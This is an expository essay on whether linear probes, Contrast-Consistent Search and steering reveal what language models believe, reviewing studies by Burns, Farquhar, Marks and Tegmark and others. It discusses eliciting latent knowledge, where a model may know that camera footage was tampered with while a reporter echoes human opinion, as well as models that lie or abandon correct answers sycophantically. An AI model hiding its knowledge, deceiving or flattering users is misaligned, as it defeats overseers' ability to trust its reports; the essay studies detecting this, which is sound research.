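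There is a good case that the probe detects something that was already in the model. If a classifier trained only on other topics, such as animals and companies, can sort true sentences about cities from false ones, the information must come from the model's activations. There is also a plausible explanation for why models would have this information. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Distinguishing true from false made the next token easier to predict, and the model developed a linear separation between the two. Azaria and Mitchell had guessed something much like this in their example about the sun and the Earth.

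A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that carrying information is not enough for belief. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but trees have no beliefs about the weather. The sceptic can also question what the small model learned. True statements appear alongside other true statements in its training text, so the model may have learned to track the kind of text it is reading, which is another property that coincides with truth.

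Levinstein and Herrmann give another reason for doubt, using the example of someone who forecasts stock prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts, and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to match the labels in any way the activations allow. Reversing the outputs of the affirmative-only probe in the example above could make it quite accurate on negated sentences, but we would learn nothing new about what the model believes.

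A probe's output isn't necessarily the model's degree of belief in a sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that an output of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate true sentences from false ones.

The best defense of probing is that a probe can provide evidence of belief, and that this evidence can improve, without anyone having to claim that decodable information is belief. Levinstein and Herrmann found a failure, Bürger and colleagues explained it, and Poulis and colleagues showed how the explanation depends on the layer. Each time a probe still works after researchers remove a property that coincided with truth, it becomes more likely that the probe detects the model's own classification of sentences as true or false.

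I find this persuasive for properties like negation, where researchers can write sentences that separate the property from truth and label them correctly. I find it less persuasive for wide acceptance. To separate that from truth, a researcher needs common misconceptions, such as the claim that humans have exactly five senses. If the probe's output for this sentence is 0.9, it may be detecting what people widely accept, or it may be detecting what the model believes, because the model has picked up the misconception from its training text. The sentence is labeled "false" in both cases, so the label doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would need other evidence, such as what the model says about the senses or what happens to its answers when someone changes the activation.

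## What does a probe trained on logical consistency treat as belief?

Supervised probes depend on people who can label sentences correctly, and sometimes nobody can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program uses the model to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look good whatever had happened. The model may well contain the information that the footage is fake, since it has to account for the tampering to predict the footage. People who see only the footage don't have that information.

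A researcher could train a reporter, a second system that reads the model's internal state and answers questions. Suppose cameras point at a diamond, and people grade the reporter's answers in situations simple enough for them to judge. The researcher wants a direct translator, which reports what the model's internal state encodes about the diamond, but may get a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would think. People are right in the simple situations, so both reporters get full marks. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the cameras to show it still in place, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same.

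A truth probe fitted to human labels could go wrong in the same way, by detecting what people would think of a sentence.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a model's representation of truth without using labels. They reasoned that this representation must obey rules of logic that few other features in the model are likely to obey, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that follows this rule.

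The researcher writes each yes-no question with both answers, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement in each of these contrast pairs is true, and the researcher doesn't have to label which one. The language model processes both statements, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ most obviously because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and does the same for the "No" statements. Burns and colleagues call this normalization. To simplify, suppose an activation is a single number that averages 6 for "Yes" statements and −6 for "No" statements, and the pair about cats has activations of 7.1 and −7.4. After normalization, these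 become 1.1 and −1.4.

A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, it outputs p⁺ = 0.75 for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ = 0.20 for the "No" statement. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

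The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. Here it is (0.75 − 0.80)² = 0.0025. The confidence loss is small when at least one output is close to 0. Here it is 0.20² = 0.04, so the total is 0.0425. To answer the question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.775, and counts anything above 0.5 as "Yes".

Other probes might give these outputs for the same pair:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
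|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.0425 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The second and third rows show why the method needs both penalties. With the consistency loss alone, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything, and with the confidence loss alone it could get one by answering 0 to everything. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe a similar loophole in tests of logical reasoning, where a model that commits to neither a claim nor its negation never contradicts itself. The method also needs normalization, because without it the activations of 7.1 and −7.4 would give outputs above 0.999 and below 0.001, and a probe that only detects the word "Yes" would score almost perfectly.

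The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe classifies cats as mammals and the other doesn't. The penalties are the same for a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues therefore used whichever reading of the outputs was more accurate on the test questions, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose the reading without labels, using sentences joined by "and".

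### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects ranging from movie reviews to common sense. One model had trained on most of these questions. Across the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, was 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate.

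They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt, to see whether a model would imitate them. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like a model giving false answers while its activations still held the true ones, but it was a single case, because the other models mostly resisted the misleading prompts.

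These models are small and old by present standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Burns and colleagues also scored the probe against the datasets' labels. If the probe correctly detected a model's misconception, its answer would be marked wrong, as a supervised probe's would be.

### Coherence as a mark of belief

The training penalties, unlike the test scores, imply that a model's beliefs are whatever inside it obeys the logic of belief. Hess and Levine (2024) adopt this standard explicitly in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, where they propose finding beliefs by looking for functions of the model's internal state that obey the laws of probability. They treat the two CCS penalties as measures of incoherence and indecisiveness, and propose extending the incoherence measure to groups of related claims. For example, the probability of "warm and rainy"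 plus the probability of "cold and rainy" should equal the probability of "rainy". If the incoherence stays high, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or the probes may have missed them.

The idea that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey, who argued for it in 1926 by treating a credence as a fair price for a bet. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. They should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and collect exactly $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests the coherence of models' forecasts, uses the standard result that a person is open to a Dutch book exactly when their credences are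 incoherent.

Ramsey's argument is about how good a person's credences are, and the unlucky bettor still has credences. Davidson made a stronger claim. In Herrmann and Levinstein's summary, he thought we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system, so isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It starts from 995 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and attributes a robust belief to the model only if the model also answers related questions consistently. Otherwise, it treats the correct answer as memorization.

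Even if Davidson is right, coherence is only a necessary condition for belief. CCS needs a nearly sufficient one, because it has to distinguish belief from everything else in the activations. Davidson also had in mind coherence among all of a person's beliefs, while CCS checks only whether the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1.

CCS also doesn't measure credences, although it uses the rule that credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the language model may be. The outputs can therefore show at best what a model believes, not how strongly it believes it.

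### What else is consistent?

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency rule. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. "Is Paris in Spain?" has 14 letters, so the probe's answer is "Yes". The consistency loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0. For a question with an odd number of letters, the losses are (0 − (1 − 1))² and min(0, 1)², which are also zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss even though its outputs depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

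Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers outputs in between. They first corrected the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version uses the smallest distance from either output to 0 or 1. Replacing each output with 1 minus itself turns the 0.75 and 0.20 for the pair about cats into 0.25 and 0.80. The consistency loss is still 0.0025 and the corrected confidence loss is still 0.04, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Doing this for selected questions can give a probe any set of answers without changing its loss.

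These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only use what is in the activations, and a model may not represent whether a question has an even number of letters. A defender of CCS can therefore reply that logical consistency only has to rule out the features a model represents prominently.

Some features other than truth are also consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple facts and their negations as contrast pairs. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the three layers reported, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, even though only about half of each were true, so the probe had learned to detect "not". Normalization is meant to prevent this, but subtracting averages leaves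 other differences in place. These probes also had a hidden layer, unlike Burns and colleagues' linear probes.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't think better normalization would solve the underlying problem. A probe might, for example, detect whether a claim is both true and widely believed. The probabilities that a claim has this property and that it lacks it add up to 1, just as they do for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes that once normalization removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of a contrast pair, the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

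### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something other than the correct answer is more prominent. They used activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on movie reviews with two possible answers, "positive" and "negative". On ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews well. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

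In a more realistic version, the prompt for each review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. However, each answer in a contrast pair also contained "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether that word matched the one in Alice's opinion. The result therefore doesn't prove that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes.

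The next experiment is harder to explain that way, because the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It showed Alice sorting short texts by topic and refusing to give the right answer for texts about companies, because she was an anti-capitalist. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as Alice would have, while on other topics they did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been further trained to follow instructions, didn't show this pattern, and in the earlier experiment its probes were misled only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

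A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews and topics, but CCS had found something else. Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most and takes no account of logic. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. In an earlier analysis of Burns and colleagues' own results, principal component analysis was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of the success of CCS therefore probably came from the contrast pairs and normalization, which make truth stand out when nothing else stands out more.

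Stricter rules of logic might help with "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would help with Alice. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few features that represent coherent beliefs, so a researcher could list them and identify the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

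The stolen diamond example has the same difficulty. Someone who trusts the hacked camera believes that the diamond is safe, that nobody has taken it, and that the alarm had no reason to go off. These beliefs are all false but consistent with one another, so a consistency test can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator.

### A condition or a norm?

CCS could also miss a model's beliefs if they are incoherent. Incoherent beliefs are possible only if coherence is a norm that beliefs can violate, rather than a condition for having beliefs.

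Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, treat logical consistency as a norm of rationality. They call something irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms apply to a language model depends on what its internal states are supposed to do. A belief is supposed to be true, so it is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text generally has no states that are supposed to be true. Its states are supposed to match the training text, which is full of contradictions, so a model that gives high probability to both a claim and its negation may be predicting text well. Further training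 that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new purpose, and the norms then apply.

This argument's weak point is the reward, because human raters can only reward what they think is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this objection. If it is right, training gives a model's states the purpose of matching human opinion, which is what the human simulator does.

For models that do aim at truth, they rely on an argument from accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. Each credence gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. The person with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain gets a total penalty of 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower these penalties to 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some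 coherent set is more accurate whatever happens.

To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues needed a definition of credence that didn't already assume coherence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability it gives to ways of agreeing with the total it gives to ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing that Paris is in France, 0.2 to disagreeing, and 0.2 to other replies, such as declining to answer. Its credence that Paris is in France is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the same calculation for "Paris is not in France" gives 0.4, the two credences add up to 1.15 instead of 1. That is irrational, but under this definition the model still has both credences.

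CCS would treat the extra 0.15 as a fault in the probe and adjust the probe's weights to reduce it. A low consistency loss is therefore poor evidence that a model's beliefs are coherent, because the researcher has selected the probe for coherence.

The definition measures only what a model reveals in its answers, which matters for the diamond example. Hofweber and colleagues say the definition won't work for models that have learned to lie.

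Their view is also closer to Davidson's than it first appears. Davidson required beliefs to be largely coherent, which allows for some inconsistencies. Someone can hold both that a model needs substantial coherence to have any beliefs and that each remaining inconsistency is a failure of rationality. Whether a model has beliefs then depends on how coherent it is.

### Measuring coherence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with a collection of measures they call CoherenceBench. In their main experiments, they measured the confidence of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters by asking it for a probability, by asking it to judge an answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", and by sampling 16 answers to see how often the same one came up.

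The probabilities that models stated when asked were far from coherent. Different answers to a factual question exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but on average the total was off by about 5. A model would reach a total of 6 if it gave six different answers to a question and was certain of each. However, these answers came from separate samples. *From Prompts to Posteriors* distinguishes between asking for related probabilities in separate conversations and asking for them all in one conversation, and the single-conversation test is weaker. A model that fails only the separate-conversation test may hold different beliefs in different conversations rather than incompatible beliefs at the same time.

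The study's best-known figure comes from the sampled answers. Matta and colleagues asked two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and compared the model's confidence with and without the answer to the first step in the prompt. They reasoned that supplying this answer makes the task logically easier, so it should never lower the model's confidence. In 31% of cases, confidence was lower when the prompt included the answer.

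This figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is sure that the film's director was Akira Kurosawa and that Kurosawa was born in Tokyo. If the prompt then names a little-known director, the model should become less sure where the director was born. This drop in confidence is coherent, since the prompt may have corrected a mistake. Matta and colleagues also point out that their sampling method assumes that how often a model gives an answer reflects its credence in it, so a violation could mean that this assumption is false.

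The same method gives clearer evidence of instability, since the model's confidence changed by 0.16 on average when the researchers paraphrased a question. The other two methods looked more consistent on this test only because they gave probabilities close to 1 for almost everything.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for coherence in the activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, which has a third class, "neither". For each pair of claims, they took the probe's outputs for each claim separately and for a sentence of the form "Given x, P", then checked whether a single probability distribution could account for all of them.

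No model's outputs were exactly coherent on more than 0.21% of pairs in any subject, but most failures were small. Making the outputs coherent typically required a change of 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

Dies and colleagues' probe is better evidence than a CCS probe, because its training didn't directly reward coherence. But some of the coherence may come from the labels. The researchers labeled the claims as true or false according to the facts, and facts are consistent with one another, so a probe that reproduced the labels well would look fairly coherent whatever the model believed. The claims were also much simpler than Matta and colleagues' two-step questions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

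Dies and colleagues also tested whether the relations between claims were related to the model's behavior. For each claim that the probe classified as believed, they calculated how often it kept enough support when paired with other claims that the model didn't reject. They matched claims with similar probe outputs and had a simulated user challenge the model about them. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's answers shifted more, on average, for claims that kept enough support less often. Most of these differences were individually too uncertain to rule out chance, but they were mostly in the same direction, and the probe wasn't trained on the challenges.

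## Must a model use an internal representation for it to count as a belief?

A probe can be accurate and coherent while detecting information that the model does not use. Suppose a model's activations distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", but erasing the difference would not change anything the model writes. Functionalists and representationalists would deny that the difference is a belief, because it has none of a belief's effects. It would not help a dispositionalist work out how the model is disposed to act.

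Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by changing an activation and observing the output. To interpret the result, they have to decide what counts as using a representation and which uses are typical of belief.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some activation into the earlier layers, which produce it, and the later layers, which turn it into output. Activations represent a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, if they meet three conditions:

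- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. If half of a set of sentences are true, someone guessing starts with one bit of uncertainty about each sentence. The activations carry information to the extent that they reduce it:

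information = uncertainty without the activation − uncertainty with it

A probe's expected penalty, calculated with base-2 logarithms, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about a sentence's truth once the activations are known. If true and false sentences are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so an average penalty of 0.3 on new sentences indicates that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about truth.

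To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher removes that information from an activation, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Erasing what one probe detects might leave behind information that the later layers decode in another way. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers and requires the intervention to make every plausible probe's output less certain, for example by moving it from 0.95 to 0.5 for "Paris is in France".

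Erasing information about one property without damaging the rest is difficult because one activation carries information about many properties. In Harding's example, the model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." If BERT relies on "man" being singular, erasing information about number should make "waves" and "wave" about equally likely. But if the erasure also damages information about which noun is the subject, BERT may make errors for that reason instead.

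Harding includes misrepresentation to explain failures. For example, BERT might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the text as having a property it lacks.

Testing whether a model uses a representation helps with false beliefs, such as a model's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that detects this belief is marked wrong when scored against the facts, but an intervention can show that the later layers treat the sentence as true, so the error is in the model rather than the probe.

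*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation as a separate condition, arguing that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain a success or failure. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation condition redundant for belief, because any model that can mark claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

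Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, and applies them to parts of a model performing a particular task. A representation of "keys" as plural could meet all three, but few people would call it a belief, so belief needs further conditions.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are meant specifically for belief. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of the representation as a belief.

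| Standard | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | The principle of charity |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are consistent, including across paraphrases and logical combinations | Decision theory |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for every subject | The investigator's practical needs |
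| Use | The model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to decide what to write | Functionalism, in effect |

Accuracy also matters because true beliefs would help explain a model's success. A representation would not be worth calling a belief if it was often wrong and its errors didn't affect the model's performance.

Coherence applies to conjunctions and rewordings as well as to a statement and its negation. A method that can decode the model's beliefs about "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Decision theorists define credences over all the logical combinations of a set of claims, and Herrmann and Levinstein apply the same standard to models. They also argue on practical grounds that we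 can't say what a model believes if the measurement changes with the wording.

Uniformity rules out a truth direction that works for numbers but not for cities, or one that reverses between the two. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A uniform representation would let researchers find out what a model believes about subjects where they don't know the answers. They concede that uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts of belief that don't need internal representations. If a model tracked the truth in a piecemeal way, they write, it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

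Functionalists have no reason to demand uniformity either. If beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers have the right causes and effects, it doesn't matter that a model stores them differently. So failing this standard is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs will be hard to measure than that it has none. What counts as uniform also depends on the available methods. A model might evaluate "A and B" at a later layer than it evaluates A, but a researcher who knew the pattern could still decode both with one systematic method.

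The use requirement comes from the idea, common to everyday psychology and decision theory, that beliefs guide action. The model must use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief", because an effect on the output is not enough. When a language model writes dialogue for a character named Alice, its representation of what Alice thinks will affect the text, but that doesn't make Alice's opinions the model's own. Researchers therefore need to know what kind of effect a belief would have.

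Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of a subject from plural to singular, the model should prefer "is" to "are". No single output follows from a belief, because what the model writes also depends on its aim. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform someone or deceive them, but it would write different things in each case.

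### Marks and Tegmark's intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether changing activations along a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models would change the models' judgment of a statement. They first identified which activations affect that judgment.

They gave the model two statements labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the model's activations. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto version, and measured how far the model's answer moved toward "TRUE". This technique is called patching.

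In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations affected the model's answer. The group over the city's name probably represented the city, and the group at the end of the prompt encoded the answer the model was about to give. The third group was over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark guessed that it represented whether the statement was true.

#### Finding a direction

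To find a truth direction in this third group, they used the mass-mean method, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

This can give a different direction from an ordinary linear probe. Suppose activations have two numbers, that being true adds 2 to the first number, and that being long adds 3 to both:

| Sentence | Activation | First number | First minus second |
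|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| True, long | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| False, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False, long | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The true sentences average (3.5, 1.5) and the false ones (1.5, 1.5), so the mean difference is (2, 0). This difference is a poor probe because it scores the long false sentence higher than the short true one. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length.

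The mean difference is better than the best probe's direction for changing an activation. Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the activation of the short false sentence gives (2, 0), which is the activation of the short true one. Adding the best probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (1, −1) instead. The probe's score rises to 2, so it now classifies the sentence as true. But the first number, which depends on truth, has moved only halfway, and the second has a value that no real sentence produces.

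#### Changing the answer

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. They gave the model statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked whether they were true. They added the direction to the third group of activations when the statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true.

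They measured the model's answer as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", which can be written D. For false statements, the size of the effect is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.45. The effect is (0.45 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

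The researchers found the first three directions in this table using statements about the locations of cities, along with the negations of those statements. The statements the model judged here were on a different subject. The last direction came from text with likely or unlikely endings.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
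| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mean difference, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean-difference direction had by far the largest effects in the smaller model. Those effects are good evidence that the model uses information along that direction to judge statements.

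The last row makes the results harder to interpret, because a direction for likely text changed many of the model's answers even though it was bad at classifying statements as true or false in general. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in these statements about Spanish words. In the negated versions, the correlation is −0.89, so intervening on those would better separate a representation of truth from a representation of likely text. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

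### Use in more than one task

Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge whether each statement was true, so the activation they changed might affect only that judgment. Someone who believes that Paris is in Spain will label that statement "true", but will also look for hotels in Spain when planning a visit and be surprised to hear French on arrival. Changing the model's label shows one effect of a belief, but other effects matter more to a functionalist.

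Herrmann and Levinstein describe two imagined examples of a broader test. In the first, a model advises someone going out in the rain, who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation affects practical advice as well as verdicts. In the second, the researcher pushes "75 is bigger than 50" toward falsity, and the model recommends the $75 record player to someone who wants the cheaper one. Herrmann and Levinstein say that comprehensive tests of use don't yet exist.

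*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) goes somewhat beyond true/false labels by studying when models retract their own answers. The models' internal states represented the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even where this conflicted with the facts. Steering the models toward "correct" by adding a direction to their activations suppressed retractions, and steering them toward "incorrect" strongly promoted retractions.

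Steering toward "incorrect" also changed what the models did before retracting. They were more likely to add information that could help check the answer, such as a person's birthplace, and they paid more attention to the answer itself. A person who doubts an answer also looks for more evidence, so this change looks more like the role of a belief than a changed label does. The representation also matched the models' behavior even when the models were wrong, which makes it a better candidate for what they believed than one that only matches the facts. Still, the behavior is a judgment about whether an answer is correct, not advice or a plan that depends on the answer.

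Steering can also fail, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on medical exam questions. The activations contained decodable information, but steering along a fixed direction didn't correct the models' errors. The models may not have used this information, or they may have used it in a way that the intervention didn't affect, so this kind of failure is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation.

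### The best direction for probing is not the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a general reason for such failures. They compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Earlier studies had compared a probe's direction with the mean difference, but Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole series of directions between the two:

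w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), rescaled to length 1

Here Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes this variation affect the direction less. In the example with short and long sentences, a λ close to 0 gives the direction of the best probe, (1, −1). Setting λ to 2.25 gives a direction proportional to (2, −1), and a very large λ gives the direction of the mean difference, (1, 0).

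A stronger intervention changes more of a model's behavior, including behavior unrelated to truth. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each intervention altered the model's predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and compared directions whose interventions altered those predictions by the same amount.

The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But directions closer to the mean difference were better for steering, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted a model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two steered better than either.

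Probing and steering can also work in different parts of a model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studied cases where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Probes could detect this in many parts of the model, but steering worked best in a few attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention mechanism, in the middle layers. The sycophancy direction overlapped little with "truthful" directions from earlier work, so resisting a user's pressure and representing facts may depend on related but separate mechanisms.

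These results make the use standard harder to apply. A model may use the information a probe detects even if steering along the probe's direction has little effect. Nor does a large effect from steering along the mean difference show that the model relies on everything the more accurate probe detected. To make a convincing case for use, a researcher has to show that the intervention changes what the probe detects and that the model's behavior changes to match.

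Even a large steering effect can have an explanation that doesn't involve belief. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward "unknown" on trivia questions. The models then declined to answer 18–44 percentage points more of the questions they had been getting wrong with unstable answers, but only 2–5 points more of those they had been getting wrong consistently. Most of the questions used to define "unknown" were ones the models had already declined to answer, so the direction may mainly represent declining rather than a belief that they don't know the answer.

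### Applying all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards together, using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they steered the models along the probes' directions, which reliably changed the models' behavior. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results, since a direction can have a reliable effect without being the most effective one.

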